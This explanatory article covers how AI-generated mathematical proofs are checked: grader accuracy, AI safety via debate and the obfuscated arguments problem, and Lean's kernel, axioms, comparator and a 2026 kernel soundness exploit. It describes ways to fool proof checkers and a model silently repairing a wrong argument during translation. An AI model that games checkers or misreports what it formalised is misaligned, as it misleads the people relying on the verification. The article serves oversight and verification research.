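Most measurements come from competition problems, because experts can mark them quickly and official solutions exist. In a study by Dekoninck and colleagues, 13 judges marked 5,062 machine-written proofs as correct or incorrect. All the judges were former International Mathematical Olympiad contestants or finalists in their countries' selection. About a tenth of the proofs were each marked by two judges, who agreed on 90.4 percent of them.

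If each judge is wrong with probability p and their mistakes are independent, the probability that two judges agree, because both are right or both are wrong, is (1 − p)² + p². For p = 0.05, this is 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905, so each judge was wrong about 5 percent of the time.

That figure mixes two kinds of mistake. Most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error, and only 57 percent of the proofs in the collection were incorrect. If every mistake was an overlooked error, each judge missed the errors in about 9 percent of the incorrect proofs, because 0.57 × 2 × 0.093 × 0.907 is about 0.096, the observed rate of disagreement. The true rate may be higher, because when two judges overlook the same error they agree, and the data don't show the mistake.

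People agree much less about marks than about whether a proof is right. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in official solutions to the 2025 USA Olympiad and had two experts mark the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark to 58 percent of the proofs and came within one point on 85 percent. None of the 20 language models tested matched the experts' marks as closely as the experts matched each other's. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts gave identical marks to only 32.3 percent of 65 answers.

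These reviewers checked short proofs for known problems. Hochster spent a hundred hours on Carolyn Dean's manuscript and missed its flaw, so it would be rash to assume that research referees catch nine errors in ten.

### How many errors models catch

Dekoninck and colleagues also tested models as judges, on 292 proofs of which 36 percent were correct. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3 percent of the time, or 90.8 percent when the majority of five runs decided. Two people agreed with each other about as often. GPT-4.1, at the bottom of the table, scored 61.4 percent, less than the 64 percent a judge would have scored by rejecting every proof.

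A reviewer that rejects every proof can still have high accuracy if most of the proofs are flawed. To avoid this problem, Naik and colleagues averaged the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed ones it rejects, so that rejecting everything scores 50 percent. On human-graded olympiad proofs, the six models they tested averaged between 76.6 and 87.7 percent. The wording of the instructions made a large difference. With a strict step-by-step prompt, models caught nearly all the flawed proofs but rejected many correct ones, and GPT-5.2's score fell by 27.3 percent.

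Naik and colleagues also tested whether a model could identify the actual error in a flawed proof. They gave 140 flawed proofs to GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download. With the harshest prompt, "Extreme Skeptic," it identified the error in 108, or 77 percent. When they combined the results from twelve differently worded prompts, only three errors had been missed every time (the paper's introduction gives five). But prompts designed to hunt for errors also led to the rejection of up to 37.3 percent of correct proofs. They therefore built a separate panel of 12 runs with varied instructions, which accepts a proof if at least eight runs do. The error-finding results call for some caution because another model, GPT-5 Mini, had identified the errors that counted as the right answers, and people checked only 15 of its 140 descriptions.

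For research mathematics the evidence is thinner. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, collected 21 machine-written proofs of First Proof's February questions, 11 that experts had accepted and 10 that they had found to be flawed. To count as catching a flawed proof, a reviewer had to point to a faulty step. The figures are averages over three runs:

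| AI reviewer | Flawed proofs caught, of 10 | Good proofs rejected, of 11 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4, reading the whole proof | 7.67 | 2.67 |
| Codex 5.4, reading the whole proof | 8 | 3.67 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 2 |
| Sun's step-by-step system | 10 | 3 |

Sun's system rewrites each step of a proof in more detail and records which earlier statements and outside theorems the step uses. If it can't complete the rewriting, it does not accept the proof. The system caught every flawed proof, but it judged 18 of 21 proofs correctly overall, the same as plain sentence-by-sentence reading. On this small sample, the system caught one more flawed proof than plain reading did, but also rejected one more correct proof.

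The good proofs that Sun's system rejected mostly relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. In one proof, experts took for granted that certain diagonal entries of a matrix were positive, but the definition in the text allowed them to be zero. An author can settle such an objection in a sentence. A volunteer who doesn't know the field may not realize how minor it is, and if the objection concerns a very long proof, it can circulate as a refutation.

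The test proofs were public, so models might have seen discussions of them in training or online. Sun discarded runs whose logs showed exposure to First Proof material. When asked to find any flaws or gaps, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly, but Sun suspected this was partly due to leaked answers. All these models predate the summer of 2026, and later ones may do better.

Models are often worse at judging their own proofs than those of others. In Dekoninck and colleagues' test, o3 judged 76.9 percent of its own proofs correctly, its lowest score for any author. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), o3 judged 81 percent of its own proofs correctly and 92 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, while Gemini did about equally well on both. Using another company's model as the reviewer is an easy precaution, but smaller models can also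 be biased. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tested several cheaper models as checkers and rejected them because they were too inaccurate or favoured certain models' proofs.

A model's specific objections to a proof are more useful than the mark it gives. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that an automatic grader's average marks for 14 models had correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 with human averages on two sets of problems, where 1 would be a perfect match. The grader still missed some high-level logical errors and marked down some unusual but correct proofs. Such mistakes can cancel out when marks are averaged to rank models, but they can make the mark for a single proof wrong.

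*QEDBench* describes graders that correctly identified a fatal error and then gave generous partial credit anyway. The opposite happened in the university courses studied in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), where the model often found a real mistake but punished it more harshly than the teaching assistants did. In both cases the comment was sound and the mark was not. (Models also look for errors in empirical papers, but there the text alone often cannot settle the matter.)

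### What a second and third reviewer add

Suppose that people submit 1,000 proofs and 300 are correct, which is close to the share of technically correct answers in DeepMind's run on the Erdős problems. Suppose each reviewer catches a false proof 60 percent of the time and never rejects a correct one. One reviewer then passes all 300 correct proofs and 40 percent of the 700 false ones, which is 280. The probability that a passed proof is correct is therefore 300/580, or about 0.52.

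If further reviewers make their mistakes independently, each one lets through only 40 percent of the false proofs that the others passed:

| Independent reviewers who all pass the proof | Correct proofs | False proofs | Probability that a passed proof is correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 300 | 280 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 300 | 112 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 300 | 45 | 0.87 |

If reviewers miss errors independently, the probability that a proof is correct after k of them approve it is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4ᵏ). But if three reviewers miss exactly the same errors, the second and third pass the same 280 false proofs as the first. The probability stays at 0.52, even though the claimant can truthfully say that three reviewers approved the proof.

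Real reviewers fall in between. Suppose 140 of the 700 false proofs contain an error that no reviewer of this type can see, and each reviewer independently catches 75 percent of the others, or 60 percent of all false proofs. After three reviewers, about 149 false proofs remain, and the probability that a remaining proof is correct is 0.67. A hundred more reviewers could raise it only to 0.68. A different kind of check that could detect the errors these reviewers miss would help more than adding reviewers of the same type.

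In Sun's results, GPT-5.4 and both versions of Codex repeatedly accepted a flawed proof by DeepMind's Aletheia. Approval from all three would have been only slightly stronger evidence that the proof was correct than approval from one.

The assumption that reviewers never reject a correct proof is generous. GPT-5.4 rejected about a quarter of Sun's good proofs. If three independent reviewers each rejected correct proofs at that rate, and all three had to approve, only about 127 of the 300 correct proofs would pass, along with the 45 false ones. The probability that an approved proof is correct would fall from 0.87 to 0.74.

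Measured figures for research-level work are close to these. *LemmaBench* (2026) tests models on lemmas from recent research papers. Human experts confirmed between 67 and 83 percent of the proofs that an AI judge accepted. If the problems and models are similar, a reader who knows only that an AI checked the proofs can expect between one in six and one in three of those it accepted to be wrong.

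A false proof is more likely to get through review if the author keeps generating proofs until one passes. Suppose the model can't solve the problem, so every attempt is false. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of false proofs will reject five different attempts in a row with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. In the other 92 percent of cases, a false proof passes review.

### Debate between a defender and a challenger

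Adding reviewers who all read a proof the same way helps little, so some researchers have given reviewers opposing jobs. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes that two AI systems argue opposite sides while a person who knows less than either decides who has won. The aim is to let people supervise AI systems whose reasoning is too long or difficult for them to follow.

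One system defends the proof, another looks for an error in it, and a judge checks the exchange. The defender splits the proof's main claim into ten smaller claims that together should imply it, and the judge checks that they do. The challenger then picks the smaller claim that looks weakest, and the defender splits that one into ten in the same way. Each round cuts the part of the proof in dispute to a tenth of its length, so a proof of 10,000 steps is reduced to a single step after four rounds. By then the judge has read 40 claims, and checks the remaining step directly.

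If the original claim is false, either the ten parts do not imply it or at least one of them is false. A good challenger can choose a false part every time and follow it down to a false step. If the proof is sound, every path ends at a true step. In the false proof about the curves, the challenger would pick step 3, and the defender would have to produce an N that works for all points. A judge who could never have thought of the triangles can still see that the defender cannot produce one.

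Debate has some experimental support, though little of it concerns mathematics. Irving and his co-authors used a program as the judge and let it see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4 percent of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people about stories that only the debating models could read. They answered 88 percent of the questions correctly after a debate and 60 percent without one. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues found mixed results for debate on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

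Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that human debaters could also avoid defeat by using vague terms and shifting their meaning later. They added cross-examination, which lets the challenger question a copy of the defender from an earlier point in the debate. The copy does not know how the argument continued, so it can't adjust its definition to fit what came later.

A debate can reach the disputed step and still go unsettled if no judge can decide whether the step is correct, as happened in the argument over Mochizuki's corollary.

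### When nobody can find the flaw

The challenger's strategy depends on knowing which part is false, but a dishonest defender can build a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano described this in late 2020 and called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, if p is an odd prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves remainder 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves remainder 64, so 91 is not prime. The calculation shows this without revealing that 91 = 7 × 13. Similar tests work quickly on numbers hundreds of digits long, even when nobody knows how to find their factors.

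A test can show that a number is not prime without finding a factor. Suppose a defender claims that such a number is prime because nothing in the required range divides it. The defender splits the range into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a divisor. At least one of these claims is false, but the challenger cannot tell which without finding a factor, and has to guess. The defender then splits the chosen part into ten again, and the challenger guesses again. If the argument has 10,000 steps and only one is false, four rounds of guessing find it in an average of one debate in 10,000. In the others, the judge sees a true final step and the defender wins, even though everyone knows the argument is wrong.

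In this example the judge could accept the remainder test as a refutation. Mathematicians do the same when they find a counterexample to a theorem before finding the mistake in its proof, and Lipton's test of proving too much also works this way. But this kind of refutation requires independent evidence that the conclusion or the method is wrong, and often a challenger has only a suspicion.

It would be worse to let the challenger win by insisting that there must be a flaw somewhere. If the number were prime, the defender's argument would look the same, and the challenger could make the same complaint. Asking the judge to weigh small doubts doesn't help much either. One false step among 10,000 means an average doubt of 0.01 percent per step, which no human judge can distinguish from certainty.

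In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras try to change the rules so that the honest side no longer faces an impossible search. They give protocols in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. The protocols cover only questions that a manageable computation, with some human judgments along the way, could answer.

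*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has the challenger assign a probability to each part of an argument instead of choosing a false part. The defender, who made the argument, then has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong, which moves the burden of the search from the challenger to the defender. A defender who has hidden an error so well that nobody can find it struggles to do this, because they know no better than the challenger where it is.

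Their guarantee requires that the conclusion not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities, and a long proof may well fail that condition. If each of 10,000 steps independently has a 99.99 percent chance of being right, the whole proof has only about a 37 percent chance of being right. At 99.999 percent per step, that rises to about 90 percent. Nobody can estimate a lemma's reliability that precisely. A cruder remedy for 10,000 steps is to write them all in a language that a program can read and have the program check every one.

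## What a proof checker certifies and what people must still check

Lean checks a long proof in the same way as a short one, so two lines are enough to follow the path from a text file to an accepted theorem:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k
theorem six_is_even : IsEven 6 := ⟨3, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on) to be even when there is a k with n = 2k. The second line states `IsEven 6` and proves it. The proof supplies k = 3 and uses `rfl` to have Lean confirm 6 = 2 × 3 by calculation.

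The part of Lean that reads this text, the elaborator, fills in what the author left out, such as the fact that k is also a natural number. It also runs tactics, programs that build pieces of a proof. For example, the tactic `ring` can prove (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1 on its own. The elaborator produces a proof term, a single expression with nothing left implicit. Lean treats a statement as a type, like "whole number" in other programming languages, and a proof as a value of that type. The kernel works out the type of the proof term and accepts the theorem only if that type matches the statement.

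Most of Lean's code can therefore contain mistakes without putting the result at risk, because a faulty tactic normally produces a term that the kernel rejects. But the kernel does not check that a definition matches its intended meaning. It uses only the formula behind `IsEven`, not what the name means to human readers. If someone types 3 instead of 2 in the first line, Lean will still accept a proof that 6 "is even," this time with k = 2, and it will also accept a proof that 9 "is even."

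The command `#print axioms` then lists the axioms a theorem depends on, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most theorems in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, need at most three standard axioms. One of these, the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick an object from any non-empty collection without giving a rule. The other two concern when Lean may treat two things as equal. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. The theorem about 6 uses none of the three.

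### Gaps, extra assumptions and altered statements

Authors who haven't finished a proof can write `sorry` in place of the missing part. Lean gives a warning but lets them use the theorem elsewhere, which is convenient in a large project. Checking the axiom list is safer than searching the final file for the word, because the gap may be in an imported file. Lean treats a `sorry` as an axiom called `sorryAx`, which appears on the list of every theorem that depends on it, however indirectly.

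Like a `sorry`, an added axiom can let a proof rely on an unproved statement. At least one claimed proof of the Collatz conjecture uses axioms this way. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 7, this takes 16 steps. *CollatzLayerA v8.1 Formal Verification of the Collatz Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026), posted in March, has 2,636 lines, 215 theorems, no `sorry` and two axioms.

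One axiom is that the conjecture holds for every number below 2¹⁰⁹. The description cites a 2020 computation by David Barina for this, but that computation had reached only 2⁶⁸. The other axiom is a "certificate" about odd steps, and the main chain of reasoning starts from it. Lean's acceptance shows only that the conjecture is true if both axioms are. Anyone can see this from the axiom list without reading the 215 theorems.

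Some proofs use extra axioms for speed. The tactic `native_decide` settles a question by compiling a program and running it. The kernel doesn't repeat the computation, so Lean records an additional axiom. Checking services can permit axioms whose names fit a pattern, but Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the manual for one such service, advises against using patterns with untrusted code, because an attacker could give a malicious axiom a matching name.

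Faults outside the kernel can also make invalid proofs appear verified. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows Lean apparently approving an absurd "proof" of the theorem. The "proof" exploits a fault in a function that extracts pieces of text. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and Trail of Bits found it with the help of GPT-5.6. The company stresses that the kernel was not to blame.

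A submitted file can also alter the statement. Lean files may contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file and can change familiar notation or tamper with Lean's record of accepted theorems. Hatfield (2026) told the Lean community about a site that tests AI-written proofs by banning 19 words, including `sorry`, and inspecting the axioms. In reply, Johan Commelin asked whether Hatfield knew about comparator, which Commelin called "the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs."

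Comparator takes two files. The challenge file contains the statement, usually with `sorry` where the proof should be, and comes from someone the reader trusts. The solution file contains the claimed proof and can come from anyone. Comparator builds them separately in a sandbox, which limits what their code can do to the rest of the computer. It then exports the results and has the kernel recheck the proof separately from any code in the solution file.

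The checker's documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, guarantees three things about a theorem that passes: its statement matches the one in the challenge file, it uses only permitted axioms, and the kernel accepts it. The user still has to trust the sandbox, the operating system and any prebuilt copy of Mathlib, since someone could have altered its definitions. Reservoir's entry for *SafeVerify*, a similar tool, lists among the tool's users a marketplace that pays bounties for theorems through smart contracts, which are programs that release money automatically. A checker used this way has to withstand deliberate attempts to fool it.

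Comparator can't check whether the challenge file states the right problem. One participant on the Lean community's chat server, whose discussions are recorded in the Zulip Chat Archive, warned against having an AI generate these files. The method assumes that "the challenge file is to be trusted under all circumstances."

People who don't want to rely on Lean's own kernel can recheck exported proofs with a separately written checker, such as nanoda or lean4lean. Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, runs such checkers on both sound and bogus proofs. According to its *sonanoda* page, an experimental variant of nanoda accepted 100 of 102 sound proofs and, more importantly for checking strangers' proofs, rejected all 49 bogus ones.

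| Trick or mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| An invalid step, or a bad term from a faulty tactic | The kernel |
| A gap filled with `sorry`, even in an imported file | The axiom list |
| An extra assumption declared as an axiom | The axiom list, if someone reads it |
| A statement that differs from the trusted one | Comparator |
| Code that tampers with Lean's record of theorems | Comparator |
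| A bug in Lean's kernel | An independent kernel, unless the proof also exploits a bug there |
| A wrong statement in the challenge file | A person |
| A formal proof that departs from the paper | A person |

### Accepted theorems with the wrong meaning

Statement fidelity is a matter of whether the formal statement says what the informal claim says. Lean accepts this theorem:

```lean
theorem strange : ∃ n : Nat, n - 1 = n := ⟨0, rfl⟩
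```

The theorem appears to mean that some number stays the same when you subtract 1. But Lean has to give 0 − 1 a value, and since `Nat` contains no negative numbers, subtraction there stops at zero. So 0 − 1 = 0, and the theorem is true. Changing `Nat` to `Int`, the type of all whole numbers including negative ones, makes the statement false.

Lean's libraries contain many such defaults. For example, dividing by zero gives zero, and the least element of an empty set of natural numbers is also zero. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows how the second default can hide a mistake. Let n be the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 always works. Lean still sets n = 0 and r = 1/(n + 1) = 1, and then proves that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. A reader would assume from this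 proof that n and r had been properly defined.

Erdős problem #124, for example, starts with a few bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is, roughly, whether every large enough number is a sum of different powers of these bases. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave Harmonic's tool Aristotle the Lean statement of the problem from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of formally stated problems, and Aristotle proved it. Alexeev reported that this statement required the fractions to add up to exactly 1, which made it weaker than the intended one. He corrected it, and Aristotle proved the corrected version too.

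Even the corrected version was easier than the problem Erdős had in mind. Terence Tao explained that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. Without that condition, the answer follows from a known theorem. The Lean statement contained one mistake by its translator and another by Erdős, and the kernel could not detect either.

Translating whole books creates more chances for such mistakes. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the translations. Jack McCarthy looked at a book in which Meta claimed to have formalized 56 percent of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the algebraic geometry portion had succeeded on the results already in Mathlib and failed on everything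 else. Meta had relied mostly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

Misstated problems are also likely to be overrepresented among the solved ones, because a slip often makes a problem easier. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 formal statements, 50 of which misstate the original problem. If it proves half of those 50 and 2 percent of the other 950, then 25 of its 44 proofs are of misstated problems. According to *Who verifies the verifier?*, DeepMind's proof-search agent happens to have proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Nobody has to reread the 448 statements it failed to prove, but it would be unwise to celebrate the 44 proofs before someone has compared each formal statement with the original conjecture.

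### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture that two checkers accepted

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean and nanoda accepted it. A reader could sensibly have begun by asking which starting number never reaches 1.

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes what happened next in a postmortem, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Any statement follows from `False`, so the same method would have disproved Fermat's Last Theorem or proved that 1 = 2. De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan reported the bug. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix, and it appeared in version 4.32.2 the same day.

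The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type lists the ways to build an object of that type. A tree, for example, can be a point with a list of smaller trees attached, so its definition uses the type "tree" inside another type, "list of trees." *The Secret Life of Inductive Types*, by ammkrn, explains that the kernel simplifies such a definition by temporarily replacing the nested part with auxiliary types. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* reports that the kernel did not check the parts it replaced.

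This mattered when a type had a phantom parameter, an input that the type requires but never uses. The replacement could remove an expression in that position before the kernel checked it, so someone could put an ill-formed expression there and derive `False` from it. The correction makes the kernel check these expressions too.

The checker nanoda did not have this bug. But *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) explains that a proof could exploit it together with an unrelated bug in another checker, as Kumar had demonstrated with nanoda. Someone had already reported the nanoda bug independently, and its developers had just fixed it, so Kumar's disproof worked only with an outdated copy of nanoda. The disproof could also get past comparator, which relies only on Lean's kernel unless the user adds another.

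A second proof checker protects well against honest mistakes if its bugs are unrelated to the first checker's. It does not protect against a person who knows a bug in each checker and writes a proof that exploits both. A language model that keeps rewriting its proof until both checkers accept it might also find such a proof, even if nobody intended it to cheat.

Three days before Kumar's exploit, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, so comparator users were safe. A later release fixed a bug that allowed a false proof to pass both Lean's kernel and nanoda without a second bug. According to The Lean Language Reference, Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have this bug.

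Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's original author, wrote about the Collatz affair in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* He said he was not gloating, since Isabelle has had such bugs too, but the question in his title is a good one. Isabelle's most widely used logic constructs inductive types from simpler ingredients outside the kernel, so a mistake in that code should lead to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem. For an important result, people can also repeat the check in a different system, where an exploit written for Lean's nested types would not work. Ramos and colleagues did this in Isabelle for the Jacobian counterexample.

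### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. It was an open problem whether a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute will accept a proof of any one of four statements as a solution. Statement A is that smooth solutions always exist in unlimited space, and B is that they always exist in a repeating box. C and D are that smooth solutions can fail to exist in those same two settings, and both allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

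On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D, amid a dispute about other researchers' influence on the work. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents working at once found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

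Statement C would be easy to formalize incorrectly in Lean. If the formal version did not require the force to stay smooth up to the moment of breakdown, an author could cause the breakdown with an infinite force, and the theorem would be worthless. C also requires that no smooth finite-energy solution exist for the chosen starting motion and force, so a proof that exhibits one flow that breaks down must also rule out any other solution that stays smooth and has finite energy.

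The mathematicians interviewed in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe that the proof is technically correct, but they have learned little from the dense 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it "is not written for humans." A formal version that followed the paper would help a reader who was stuck on a step, but on 6 October Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his co-authors Bastounis and Circelli reported that OpenAI's formal version does not follow the paper.

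They compared two estimates in the paper with the closest theorems in a fixed version of OpenAI's public code. They told GPT-6 Astra that they suspected a faulty translation and asked it to point out discrepancies. The model took about three minutes per estimate. They then went through the paper and the code themselves, a process they call delicate and highly time-consuming.

The first mismatch is in Lemma 8.6, about functions that repeat in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern. Such a function is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. The smoother the function, the faster the sizes of its waves shrink as |k| grows. If the function has bounds on d derivatives, they shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵈ. Solving the equation in the lemma weakens this bound by a factor of |k|, and taking m derivatives of the solution weakens it by a further factor of |k|ᵐ.

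The paper starts with m + 4 derivatives, so the waves in the answer shrink like 1/|k|³. The number of pairs at a distance of about r from zero is roughly proportional to r, so they contribute about r × 1/r³ = 1/r². Adding this up over all r gives a finite total, which the lemma needs. The Lean theorem starts with m + 5 derivatives and gets 1/|k|⁴.

The theorem Lean checked assumes more than the estimate printed in the paper and is therefore weaker, so Lean has not checked the printed estimate. That estimate looks correct, because the calculation with m + 4 is standard and works, and the functions involved have as many derivatives as needed. But a reader has to confirm this separately, since the Lean certificate doesn't cover it.

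The second, more fundamental mismatch is in the step that rules out another solution by showing that the difference between two supposed solutions is zero. Both the paper and the Lean version need to bound the effect of pressure far from the centre. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference, while Lean's also depends on how steeply the difference changes from place to place. Bastounis and colleagues found the two bounds hard to compare.

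The proofs also differ. The paper cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses a simpler case of that theorem, which is much easier to prove from scratch, and adds other steps to make up for it. This was a sensible choice if the published theorem was not available in Lean.

A translation can also hide a mistake, as a small example from Bastounis and colleagues shows. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the correct value is 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The only test was whether the file compiled, so it could not detect that the model had repaired the argument instead of just translating it.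 Someone who saw only the original proof and heard that Lean had accepted it would have believed the wrong factorization.

The study does not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. Hansen thinks that the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. In the same article, OpenAI replies that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the proof in the paper has not been formally checked, and there is no paper for the one that has. Two mismatched estimates do not establish that the proofs are distinct overall, especially since each had a recognizable counterpart in the code. But Bastounis and colleagues warn that there may be more mismatches, and they expect substantial ones in OpenAI's accompanying proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

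They also make the much broader claim that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Such a system would have to decide whether each definition makes sense, and they show that this can be harder than the halting problem, the problem of telling whether any given program will ever stop. But the theorem concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out someone comparing one 166-page paper with its code. Similarly, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves the halting problem, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop.

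### What a usable certificate contains

A month before the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI released ten results in fields ranging from sphere packing to cryptography. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that an unreleased model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalized each argument in a "Lean certificate." OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness. The announcement of the ten results links to the certificates without describing their contents, but the results themselves give a good idea of what an outside checker would need.

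One of them settles Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns convex bodies (solid shapes without dents) whose centre of mass is the only point inside with whole-number coordinates. The conjecture was that the largest possible volume in n dimensions is (n + 1)ⁿ/n!. A reader can test the formal statement in one dimension, where a convex body is an interval and its volume is its length. An interval centred on 0 with no other whole number inside can extend at most from −1 to 1, so its length is at most 2. The formula also gives 2¹/1! = 2. A certificate could include this case as a small separate theorem, whose proof might well fail if a definition were faulty.

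Another of the ten results is that non-sofic groups exist. A group is a collection of reversible operations that can be combined, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. It is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. The formal statement might be a single line claiming that some group is not sofic, and the difficulty would lie in the definition of "sofic". If that definition required perfect imitation, the kernel would accept a proof that used examples known for decades.

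The reader needs a short challenge file with the statement and any definitions that Mathlib lacks. In a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, a Lean user recommended challenge files that import nothing from outside Mathlib, because "they provide a clear target." The certificate should also come with the list of axioms, the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, and the name and version of every independent checker that has accepted the proof. After the Collatz disproof, "nanoda agrees" is of little value without a version number.

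If the certificate is supposed to support a paper, readers also need a guide from each lemma to its Lean counterpart. *Unit* (2026), which discusses Hansen's findings, proposes organizing formal proofs so that each named notion in the text has one definition in the code and each lemma or step has one declaration. This structure is meant to help people compare the text with the code, but they must still judge whether the two match. With such a guide, anyone checking Lemma 8.6 would have seen m + 4 next to m + 5.

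OpenAI also published the model's narration of its thinking for each August result and estimated that finding all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its prices for a released model. Most claimants disclose less about how they got their results. But OpenAI calls the ten a selection, and the announcement doesn't give the number of problems the model tried.

### What is left for people

Once the kernel has accepted a proof, people still have to:

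- read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, and try them on cases with known answers, particularly those involving zero or an empty set;
- decide whether this is the question people were asking, which for Erdős #124 meant going back to three old papers;
- find out why any non-standard axiom is there, and rerun the check with up-to-date versions of comparator and an independent kernel;
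- compare the paper with the formal proof lemma by lemma, or else referee the paper as if the formal proof did not exist;
- find out whether the result is new and how the claimant produced it;
- work out why the theorem is true and explain it to others.

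## Releasing hundreds of unchecked results at once

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematical problems, and on 6 October 2026 it published 722 of the resulting manuscripts in a public GitHub repository. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups, which OpenAI calls families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so there are far fewer results than manuscripts. Even so, a specialist who read one manuscript a week would need almost 14 years to read them all.

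Some of the claims are about famous problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that certain problems are hard for computers to solve even approximately, and a claimed answer to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s. A third claim is that none of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros has real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all have real part exactly 1/2.

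OpenAI says most results came from one fixed procedure, which used on average as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Scientific American reported that nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises people to treat this account as unverified until they can run the model themselves.

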